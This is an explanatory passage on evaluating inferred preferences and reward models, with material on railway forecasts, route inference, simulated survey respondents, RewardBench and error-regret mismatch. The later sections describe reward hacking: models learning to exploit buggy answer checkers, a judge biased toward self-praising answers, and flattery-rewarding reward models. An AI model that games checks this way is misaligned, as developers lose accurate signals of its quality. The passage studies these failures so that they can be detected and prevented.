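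This is partly why the person concerned still has the best claim to correct the record. Choice blindness mostly leads people to accept things that are wrong, and when someone does object, they usually have a reason. The person also knows things that onlookers don't. How to interpret the lunch walk and the coffee trips depended on what the walker knew, and she can say whether she had realised that the nearer branch was open. That is easier to answer than why she preferred one face to another, or whether a list of ten themes describes her taste in films. Onlookers can also be misled by a plausible summary, and they would be reading it with less information.

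A person's claim to be the judge of their own preferences has limits. Bob the smoker may be in denial, and a close friend might describe his values better than he does. People can also give different answers on different days. But the claim doesn't rest only on accuracy. If a system chooses someone's lunch, films or medical care, that person has to live with the result, so they have a right to object even when a friend would have guessed better.

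Researchers can make people's judgements of their own preferences more reliable by changing how they ask. They can ask what someone wants before showing them the method's summary of their preferences, so that the summary can't influence the answer. They can also mix in summaries they know are wrong, such as another participant's, and count how often people approve them. Asking people to choose between two summaries, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, is better than asking them to approve one, because someone who would agree with anything has no reason to favour either. This comparison works less well when one summary contains the person's own edits.

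## Predicting choices that people go on to make

Researchers can also test an inferred preference by waiting to see what the person chooses. They hide some of the person's choices from the method, infer preferences from the rest, and count how many of the *held-out choices* the method predicts. Wojtowicz and colleagues held out one choice per person to test whether people's corrections to their own summaries improved predictions.

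### People don't always agree with themselves

We should not expect any method to predict every answer, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a group of people fill in a survey twice, two weeks apart, and give the same answer to 80% of the questions. This 80% is called a consistency ceiling. If a method predicts 72% of their first answers, researchers divide 72 by 80 and say that it reaches 90% of the attainable accuracy.

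This ceiling measures whether people repeat their answers, not whether the answers are correct. Someone who misreads a question the same way both times is consistent, and so is an office worker who takes tea in both weeks because the coffee machine is still broken.

The rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't a strict ceiling on how accurately a method can predict them. If someone answers yes to a question on nine days out of ten, regardless of what they said last time, the chance that they give the same answer on two different days is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A method that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, which is about 110% of the supposed maximum.

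The length of the wait between surveys also affects the result. If the second survey came a year later and people repeated only 75% of their answers, the same 72% would be 96% of the ceiling, even though the method hadn't improved.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast how many commuters around San Francisco would use BART, a new railway, before anyone could ride it. They fitted a noisily rational choice model to the ways people already got to work, in which the value of each option depended on features such as its cost and journey time. They could describe BART by the same features, so they could estimate how many people would take it.

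McFadden's Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), compares the predictions for 631 commuters with what they did once BART was running.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART had been 15%. McFadden's was almost exactly right, but he admitted that this was partly luck, since its standard error was about 2.5 percentage points. The other rows give a better idea of the model's accuracy. It underestimated how many people would drive alone and overestimated how many would share cars or take the bus, and these errors cancelled out because the shares have to add up to 100%.

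Errors about individuals cancelled out too. Adding up every commuter's predicted chance of taking BART gives 40 expected riders, and 39 people took it. But about 29 of those 40 come from small chances assigned to people who travelled some other way. The model had given the people who did take BART an average chance of only 29%. That isn't necessarily a fault, since most people with a 29% chance of doing something won't do it. But it makes the model much better for planning how many trains to run than for advising a particular commuter on how to get to work.

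The model's formula can also go wrong when a new option closely resembles an old one. Suppose half a town drives and half takes a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The formula predicts that a third of people will choose each option, so the predicted share who drive falls from a half to a third, even though drivers have no new reason to switch. BART was more like a bus than a car, so this flaw would tend to make the forecast for buses too high, and that forecast was in fact too high.

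Even so, this is one of the more convincing tests of an inferred preference. The commuters faced an option that wasn't in the data, and the team could still make a useful prediction from the weights it had inferred for time and money.

### Ten million journeys on familiar roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used far more data, but its test involved much less change. It inferred rewards from 110 million journeys and tested them on 10 million others. All the journeys came from the same two weeks, though the test journeys were on different dates from the training ones.

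For each test journey, the researchers found the route with the highest inferred reward between the start and the destination. They counted it as a match only if the traveller had taken exactly that route. The average car journey passed through about 100 road segments, so a single detour down a side street prevented a match. They also measured the overlap between the two routes by dividing the number of road segments on both by the number on at least one.

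| How the route was chosen | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 38.9% | 65% |
| Fastest, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns | 42.8% | 69% |
| Highest inferred reward | 49.6% | 72% |

IRL raised the worldwide match rate for driving by nearly 7 percentage points over the hand-tuned version, or about 16% in relative terms. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in a smaller area, the relative gain was about 24%.

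A match doesn't reveal much about why a driver chose a route. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and someone who hates turning corners will both take the main road if it is fast and straight. As with the 99 days of boring work, only journeys where the two preferences lead to different routes can distinguish them. A mismatch can be just as uninformative. If the predicted route is only five seconds faster than another, a driver who takes the slower one loses almost no time, but the prediction counts as wrong.

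Not all of the improvement came from learning drivers' tastes. In the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues compared versions, hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7% of drives. A reward based on general features, such as distance and road type, raised this to 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustable reward for each road segment raised it to 50.3%, so more than half of the gain came from this last step.

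The researchers examined some of the segments with the largest adjustments and found mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method gave it a large positive reward. That reward made up for the map's error rather than showing that drivers especially liked the road. The adjustment improves the directions while the map is wrong, but if someone corrected the map and kept the adjustment, the road could look better than it is.

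The journeys also came from people who were using the app for navigation. Some of them presumably took a route because the app suggested it, so the data partly reflects Google's suggestions rather than what drivers want. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. That may not matter much for giving directions, but it would matter if a city used the same rewards to decide where to build a road.

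### Simulating a thousand people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's answers to questions about almost anything, rather than a single kind of choice such as a route. An automated interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time and told it to answer questions as that person would.

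The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations matched their first answers 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were consistent. For simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics, that figure was 71%.

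In a later revision, the researchers repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They also tried giving the model a person's other survey answers along with the interview. The last column below shows how much of the gap each method closes between predicting the most common answer for everyone and matching people's own consistency.

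| Basis of the prediction | Agreement | Share of ceiling | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about individuals already reaches 75% of the ceiling, so a figure like 92% sounds closer to perfect than it is. The last column is a fairer measure of what the simulations learned about individuals. By that measure, the model learns a good deal from two hours of conversation and almost nothing from a list of demographic facts.

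Some of what the model learned didn't require any inference about preferences. Even after the researchers removed the near-duplicates, the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for working out the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. The participants played five games for real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. So the interviews didn't make the predictions more accurate, even though there was room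 to improve. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money or their reputation is at stake. This is a serious limitation on using such simulations to make decisions on a person's behalf.

In five psychology experiments that the participants took part in, the simulations with the most information also overestimated the size of the effects, by a median factor of 4.9. They still ranked the five effects in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, so the correlation alone would have made them look much more accurate than they were.

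### Choosing between real designs

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, also tested simulated preferences, using choices from ordinary business. They collected 29 studies in which organisations had asked people to pick their favourite of several designs, such as layouts for an app. The studies contained 78 such choices and involved 2,073 people. They showed the same designs to language models, described the audience, and asked the models to answer as members of that audience would.

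GPT 4.1 picked the real audience's favourite design in 53% of cases and GPT 5.2 in 65%. Random guessing would get 50% when there are only two designs. Describing the audience in more detail made almost no difference. Simulating people one at a time gave worse results, because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. The spread of simulated choices then differed significantly from the real one in 91% of cases, compared with 44% when the model produced answers for a whole audience at once.

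The explanations also differed. Real people sometimes disliked every option or didn't want to share information that a design asked for. The simulated people never said they disliked every option, and they often praised features that were identical in all the designs.

This study has no consistency ceiling, so it is hard to say how bad 65% is. Each organisation had asked about 71 people on average. If 55% of all users prefer one of two designs, two separate groups of 71 people will agree on the favourite only about 68% of the time. If 60% prefer it, the groups will agree about 92% of the time. The real audiences mostly had fairly clear favourites, so sampling noise probably doesn't account for most of the shortfall. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

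The results don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations drew on long interviews and mostly predicted opinions that people can put into words. But both teams have a commercial interest in the answer. Kuric and his colleagues work for a company that runs tests with real users, and after the original study, several members of Park's team co-founded a company that sells simulations.

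Some researchers try to predict the answers of whole populations rather than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests its authors' own system on opinion surveys. In 84.3% of cases, the system correctly predicted which way the answers of different groups would differ, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 given a few examples. But on new questions, Claude's predictions were closer to the real spread of answers. About 3.3% of its predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the survey exactly, compared with 4.7% for the specialised system.

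### Who should get the kidney?

A single ceiling for a whole survey hides large differences between questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with their details rearranged to make the repetition less noticeable.

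In the larger of the two studies, which had 82 participants, three of the repeated questions had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life rather than 5, had waited longer, and had more elderly relatives to look after than the second patient. On these questions, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time.

The other three questions were harder. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week instead of 10. Across all the sessions, 63% of answers favoured the first patient. On the hard questions, people made their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time.

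How often someone makes their usual choice is a more generous measure of stability than the one used for the survey ceiling, because it can never fall below 50%. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time.

Participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips of the finger don't explain the changes in their answers. They changed their answers more on questions they found difficult.

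A noisily rational choice model would treat someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time as having a stable preference, with a difference in value of about 1.8 when β = 1. But the person may instead weigh the patients' circumstances differently on different days. Boerstler and colleagues found some support for this. When they fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions, the models made significantly different predictions. If so, there may be no single set of weights to infer, and a method that reports one is describing an average of several sets.

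People's views still differ in lasting ways. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney choices collected over two weeks, found that a model fitted to each individual predicted choices better than a model fitted to a group.

Predictions can be very accurate on easy dilemmas because people answer them consistently, but nearly everyone gives the same answer, so a method can predict it without any information about the individual. People disagree more on hard dilemmas, but each person's own answer is also more likely to change from one day to the next, which limits how accurate predictions can be. Researchers can partly address this by asking each hard question several times and comparing the method's prediction with the person's most common answer.

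### When the average is right and the groups disappear

Predicted preferences are sometimes used to represent a whole community. On online consultation platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber, people submit proposals and vote on each other's. There are too many proposals for anyone to read them all, so software predicts the votes people didn't cast. Organisers then use the actual and predicted votes to see which proposals have broad support and which groups disagree.

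Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, argue that the usual test, the share of hidden votes predicted correctly, can miss serious distortions. In one of their examples, group A supports one proposal and opposes another, and group B does the opposite. A method predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups. These predictions erase the disagreement between the groups, but a test for unequal accuracy doesn't detect the problem because the method is equally inaccurate for each group.

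The predictions in that example are poor overall, but adding proposals on which everyone agrees makes their accuracy look good too. Suppose each group has five members who vote on ten proposals, and the method predicts the same vote for everybody.

| Proposals | Group A | Group B | Prediction for everyone | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Support | Support | Support | 40 of 40 |
| 5 to 8 | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | 40 of 40 |
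| 9 | Support | Oppose | Support | 5 of 10 |
| 10 | Oppose | Support | Support | 5 of 10 |

The method gets 90 of the 100 votes right and is 90% accurate for each group. Yet in the completed table, all ten people agree about everything, and they all support two proposals that in fact each divide the community in half.

A few errors can also make a popular proposal look unpopular. In another of the researchers' examples, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly but puts one proposal's approval at 40% when it is actually 80%. Two errors can cause this. Suppose there are eight hidden votes, and five of them concern the same proposal, which four people support and one opposes. If the method mistakes two of the supporters for opponents and gets the other six votes right, the proposal's predicted approval is 40%.

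Lequeu and colleagues tested several methods on 14 real consultations to see whether this happens in practice. Accuracy was a poor guide to distortion. It explained only 5% of the variation in how often a proposal's approval rate stayed within a statistically plausible range, and 13% of the variation in how much the methods distorted the views of political groups. The most accurate method ranked fifth on the first measure and sixth on the second.

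For each proposal, the researchers also found the group whose approval rate the method got most wrong. Even for the best method, this error averaged about 22 percentage points. Small samples may account for part of the error. Only three consultations recorded group membership, and in two of those the average proposal had about six votes in total, so a single wrong prediction could change a group's predicted approval rate a lot. The test of plausible approval rates doesn't depend on these groups, though, and no method got 95% of proposals within the plausible range in any consultation.

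Collecting more votes from each participant made the predictions more accurate and reduced the distortion of groups' views, but it hardly changed how many proposals ended up with a plausible approval rate.

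## Testing reward models on answers that can be proved right or wrong

Reward models score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Researchers can test them on questions with a fixed correct answer, such as the sum of a column of figures, whereas people's judgements and choices can change from one week to the next.

To test a reward model, a researcher takes a question and two answers, one of which is better, and has the model score each answer separately. The model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so 3.2 and 3.1 count the same as 9 and −4.

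### Why benchmark builders like facts

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, could instead use pairs of answers that people have voted on. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The best reward model they tested agreed with 67% of the votes. Voters have different tastes, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements are the reward model's mistakes.

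Pairs in which one answer has a checkable error, such as a bug, a wrong sum or a failure to follow an instruction, avoid this problem. If a reward model gives the wrong sum a higher score, it has made a mistake. Frick and colleagues add that an answer's style can influence voters but doesn't affect a label for correctness. They make the mild normative assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

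*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 questions about chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Some coding questions pair a working program with one that has a bug. Several reward models soon scored above 90%.

Frick and colleagues suspected that such scores overstated reward models' accuracy, because benchmark builders often create the worse answer by deliberately adding errors to a good one, and these errors don't look like natural ones. They made harder pairs by asking one language model the same question 32 times, checking the answers automatically, and pairing a right answer with a wrong one. The best reward model picked the right answer in about 69% of these pairs.

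### A harder benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 questions. About 70% are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused questions from other tests. In five of the six categories, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right answer the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

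Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. Part of the drop would come from the format alone, because a reward model that wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently of the others, beats three wrong answers only 73% of the time. Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agreed less closely about other developers' reward models than about those they had trained. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

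The last column of the table gives the best score in each category among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list.

| Category | Questions | How the researchers established the right answer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus: staying on topic | 495 | They had a language model answer altered questions to produce the wrong answers | 98.4 |
| Safety: when to refuse | 450 | They applied written rules and checked by hand | 96.9 |
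| Ties: several right answers | 102 | They checked by hand | 90.6 |
| Maths | 183 | They took a majority vote of generated answers, then checked by hand | 89.8 |
| Factuality | 475 | They required two language models to agree | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They ran a program that tests whether the answer follows the rule | 66.3 |

Focus and safety were nearly solved, but models were still far from reliable at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. No single model achieved all of these scores, and the best average was 84.1. The scores date from 2025, so the best models today probably do better. The benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tests AI judges on every category except ties.

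The ties category has its own scoring rule, under which a reward model gets full marks only if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than any gap between right answers. One question asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are both right and "brown" is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives them 5, 3 and 2.5. Both right answers score above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is 2, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.5. Training a language model on these scores would push it more towards saying "red" every time than towards avoiding "brown".

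Only about a quarter of the benchmark's questions (445 of 1,865) are in categories whose answers anyone could verify, which are precise instructions, maths and ties. The factuality labels depend on two language models that may share a misconception. In one safety question, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the refusal is labelled as the better answer. Many people would agree, but others would say that someone who is going to build one anyway is safer with good instructions. A score of 97% on safety therefore shows close agreement with the benchmark's rules about refusals, which are matters of judgement.

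### What one label covers

In one of the maths questions, a user gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. It is acute and scalene, because every angle is below 90° and no two are equal. One of the wrong answers calls it obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. People can label this answer wrong with almost complete certainty.

But the person asking is probably a student, and the label records only whether the answer about the triangle is correct. An answer could be labeled "correct" even if it began by remarking that most twelve-year-olds know this, or left out the explanation, so that the student is just as stuck on the next question. If the question is graded homework, giving the answer at all may be unfair to classmates who did their own work, and the label wouldn't reflect that either.

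A reward model could get full marks in maths even if it scored rude answers above polite ones and bare answers above helpful ones, because the maths category never compares two correct answers to the same question. The ties category does compare correct answers, but only to check that the reward model doesn't strongly favour one over another, such as red over blue when the question asks for any colour of the rainbow.

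Some newer benchmarks cover matters that facts can't settle, so their reference answers are less certain. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual people's preferences, and *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations. *PRMB* checked its benchmark's usefulness by measuring how closely the replies each reward model picked resembled those of a reference counsellor, which is a rough guide to whether a reply would help someone in distress.

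### Does a high score lead to a good system?

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several answers to a question and the reward model picks one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF demands more of the reward model, because training keeps pushing the language model towards high scores whether or not its answers improve.

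Several teams have tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the answers it is used to produce. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible improvement a system achieved when it used one of the others instead. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling.

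*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used six reward models to train a small language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 to train each of four language models. Frick and colleagues used DPO, a simpler training method, to train a language model with each of nine leading reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the results.

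| Study | Use of the reward models | Correlation between accuracy and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues, own benchmark | DPO training | 0.77 |
| Frick and colleagues, first RewardBench | DPO training | Negative |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
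| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | −0.28 or −0.51, depending on the test answers |

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method. Findings on how well accuracy predicts training results vary widely, partly because the teams compared different ranges of reward models. Wen and colleagues included some that they had deliberately made bad, which are easy to tell from good ones. Frick and colleagues chose only popular, high-scoring models.

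Malik and colleagues found both patterns in a separate experiment that trained systems with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good systems. A benchmark may therefore be useful for rejecting bad reward models even if it cannot rank the good ones.

The negative correlations in the last row are partly a product of the design. With only six reward models, a single one can change the correlation a lot, and Razin and colleagues built one to be perfectly accurate but poor at improving the model trained with it. They note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement. The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. It comes from nine reward models, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues arrived at it after comparing many possible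 measures.

The teams also had to decide what counts as quality. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues all used another reward model as the truth, so their experiments can't reveal an error that all reward models share. Frick and colleagues used real people's votes. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate it, failures in training and evaluation are correlated. If voters like flattery, a reward model that rewards flattery will do well in both training and evaluation.

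### High scores, no improvement

*Think Twice* (2025) reports scores on the first RewardBench for five of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used. Together, the two sets of results show that a high score can mean little. The third column gives accuracy on the harder pairs, in which the right and wrong answers came from the same language model. The last column gives the trained system's Chatbot Arena score, which works like a chess rating.

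| Reward model | First RewardBench | Harder pairs | Trained system's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 60% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0% | 61% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 92.5% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 93.8% | 56% | 1173 |

Before this training, the language model's rating was 1178. Training with any of the four reward models that scored highest in the table lowered the rating slightly, though within the margin of error, while training with the lowest-scoring one raised it. Athene-RM-70B produced the largest gain of the nine, raising the rating to 1216. On the usual chess scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, so even the largest gain was modest.

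Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the rating of the language model trained with it better than its average score did. This is probably because a language model in training can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of the field, cites similar results as a reason to design leaderboards that expose shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

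### Why equally accurate reward models train different systems

Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Then we can calculate from the model's accuracy how much better a high-scoring answer is likely to be. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward 1 point above average. At 90% accuracy, the expected true reward is about 1.8 points above average.

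Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with their experiments and found cases that didn't fit. As the system relied more heavily on the imperfect reward models, answer quality hardly fell with one choice of true reward but fell for nearly all the models with another, even at similar levels of accuracy. The effect of an error therefore depends on where it occurs. Training produces better and better answers, so an error in comparing two good answers does more harm than one in comparing two terrible ones. In their reinforcement learning experiments, accuracy predicted the results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones.

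Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, which training depends on. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly half the time. One reward model scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, but at the start of training the second pushes the language model towards the right answer only a hundredth as strongly.

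Multiplying all the second reward model's scores by 100 would fix that, and researchers routinely put reward models on the same scale. But rescaling doesn't help if the reward model uses most of its range on answers the language model never writes, for example by giving gibberish a score of −1. Razin and colleagues therefore looked at how much the scores vary among the answers the language model is likely to give, which they call the *reward variance*. They proved that training must be slow when this variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. In their experiment, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training data, and a measure combining variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

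Accuracy still matters, because a reward model with high variance can quickly train a model toward the wrong behavior. When training continued long enough with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stopped rising earlier than with a more accurate one, and sometimes fell.

Shang and colleagues found that some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the language model gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. In their simplified setting, the initial push towards an answer is

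push = (probability of the answer) × (its reward − average reward)

The push from training is 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37 for the mediocre one. The push towards the mediocre answer is therefore about 26 times stronger, and the language model can get stuck giving that answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, and only the best answer gets a positive push. An accuracy test would mark the reward model down for this error, even though the error helps it train a better language model.

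Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

These effects all depend on which answers the language model tends to give, so the best reward model for one system may be a poor choice for another. Malik and colleagues found that even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the system when the reward model and the language model came from different families. They advise developers to use the method that produced a high-scoring reward model on their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

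Researchers have proposed several measures that might predict results better than accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons, and finds that a score that also checks those reasons correlates at 0.95 with the quality of the trained system, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. However, the accuracies in that comparison all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how badly a reward model copes with altered inputs, and reports a correlation of −0.88 between this measure and the trained system's performance on altered inputs. The designers of both measures ran the comparisons themselves, so independent tests would be useful. Mathematicians have also shown that high regret is possible even when average error is very low, as the next section explains.

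### When the checker is wrong

Even when an answer can be proved right or wrong, the program or person checking it can make a mistake. Malik and colleagues verified every maths question by hand because programs that extract the final answer from a page of working often make mistakes. Such a mistake invalidates one question in a benchmark, but it can do much more damage in training, where developers often replace the reward model with a program and reward a language model whenever the program accepts its answer.

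Suppose the question is 17 + 25, and the program accepts any answer that contains "42". It would accept "Some people say 42, but the answer is 52". A language model can learn to exploit this flaw during training without seeing the program's code. If it happens to write an answer like that and gets rewarded, it will write more of them.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) put realistic bugs into programs that check maths answers, code and the structured commands that language models use to operate other software. The faulty checkers accepted more than half of the wrong answers in every category, and over 80% in two of them. Stricter versions accepted none of these answers. These rates don't measure how often ordinary checkers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the wrong answers to trigger them.

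Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without clearly giving it as the final answer. Whether those should count as wrong depends on how strict the task is meant to be. Another checker accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it hadn't been able to read any of them. A low rate of false acceptances is therefore meaningless unless the checker can read the answers.

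A simple search program could exploit the planted bugs without seeing the code. On the maths questions, its final answers earned 97% of the possible reward, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of them.

That search chose among ready-made answers, but the same thing happens when a language model learns from an AI judge, which developers use for tasks that no program can check. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge. In one case, the judge gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. A small language model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. The language model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task that they tried.

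Ray recommends testing the checker before training begins. Developers should write answers they know are wrong, run them through both the checker and a stricter version, and examine every answer that only the stricter version rejects. After fixing the flaws, they should repeat the test with new wrong answers, since a checker can reject the old ones and still have the same weakness. They should also include right answers in unusual forms, because a checker so strict that it accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2" would train a language model to avoid a correct answer.

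## Whether success on easy cases carries over to hard ones

People can easily check an inference about drinks or arithmetic. They would benefit more from help with pensions or medical treatment, where a wrong inference does more harm and is harder to notice. A method's results on drinks matter for those decisions only if success on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

### How a tiny average error can cause high regret

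In most machine learning, a model that makes few errors on its test cases will also make few errors on later cases from the same source. Training an agent on an inferred reward function breaks that condition, because the agent looks for whatever scores highest, which may be something the test cases hardly covered. This is why Mirage, the reward function that was too high at one spot in a maze, produced such a bad agent.

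Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch* and work out when it can occur. They measure error as the average gap between the inferred and the true reward, divided by the range of true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a *data distribution* (how often each case appears in the data) safe if every reward function with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below some limit L. A single reward function that breaks this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely anyone is to infer it.

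If every possible case has some chance of appearing, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. As the average error approaches zero, there is no room left for a large error on any one case. Fluri and colleagues proved that ε is small enough if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability of any case) × L

A return is the total reward a policy earns, with later rewards discounted by γ. The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of single rewards, because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ). In that most favourable case, the terms in γ cancel. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, then

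ε < 0.000001 × 0.1/√2 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸

So the average error has to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the range of rewards. Fluri and colleagues also proved that this limit is tight to within a factor of √2.

An inferred reward can have a tiny average error on test cases and still lead to bad choices. Suppose a drinks machine chooses among many drinks, the best worth 1 and the worst worth 0, and one drink worth 0.9 makes up a millionth of the test cases. If the inferred reward overrates this drink by just over 0.1, the average error rises by only about 10⁻⁷, but the machine now serves it every time, and the regret is 0.1. If the rare item is instead a cup of cleaning fluid worth 0, and the inferred reward puts it just above 1, the average error rises by only about 10⁻⁶, but the regret is 1.

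A test that contains only cases people can check gives all other cases a probability of zero. The smallest probability in the formula is then also zero, so even a perfect score guarantees nothing about those other cases.

### Rare ways of doing badly

Developers can rarely reach that accuracy, so they might settle for an average error of 1%. Fluri and colleagues proved that, for any fixed limit like this, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy's cases make up less than that share of the data. An inferred reward can give those cases the top score and still stay within the limit if it is exactly right everywhere else.

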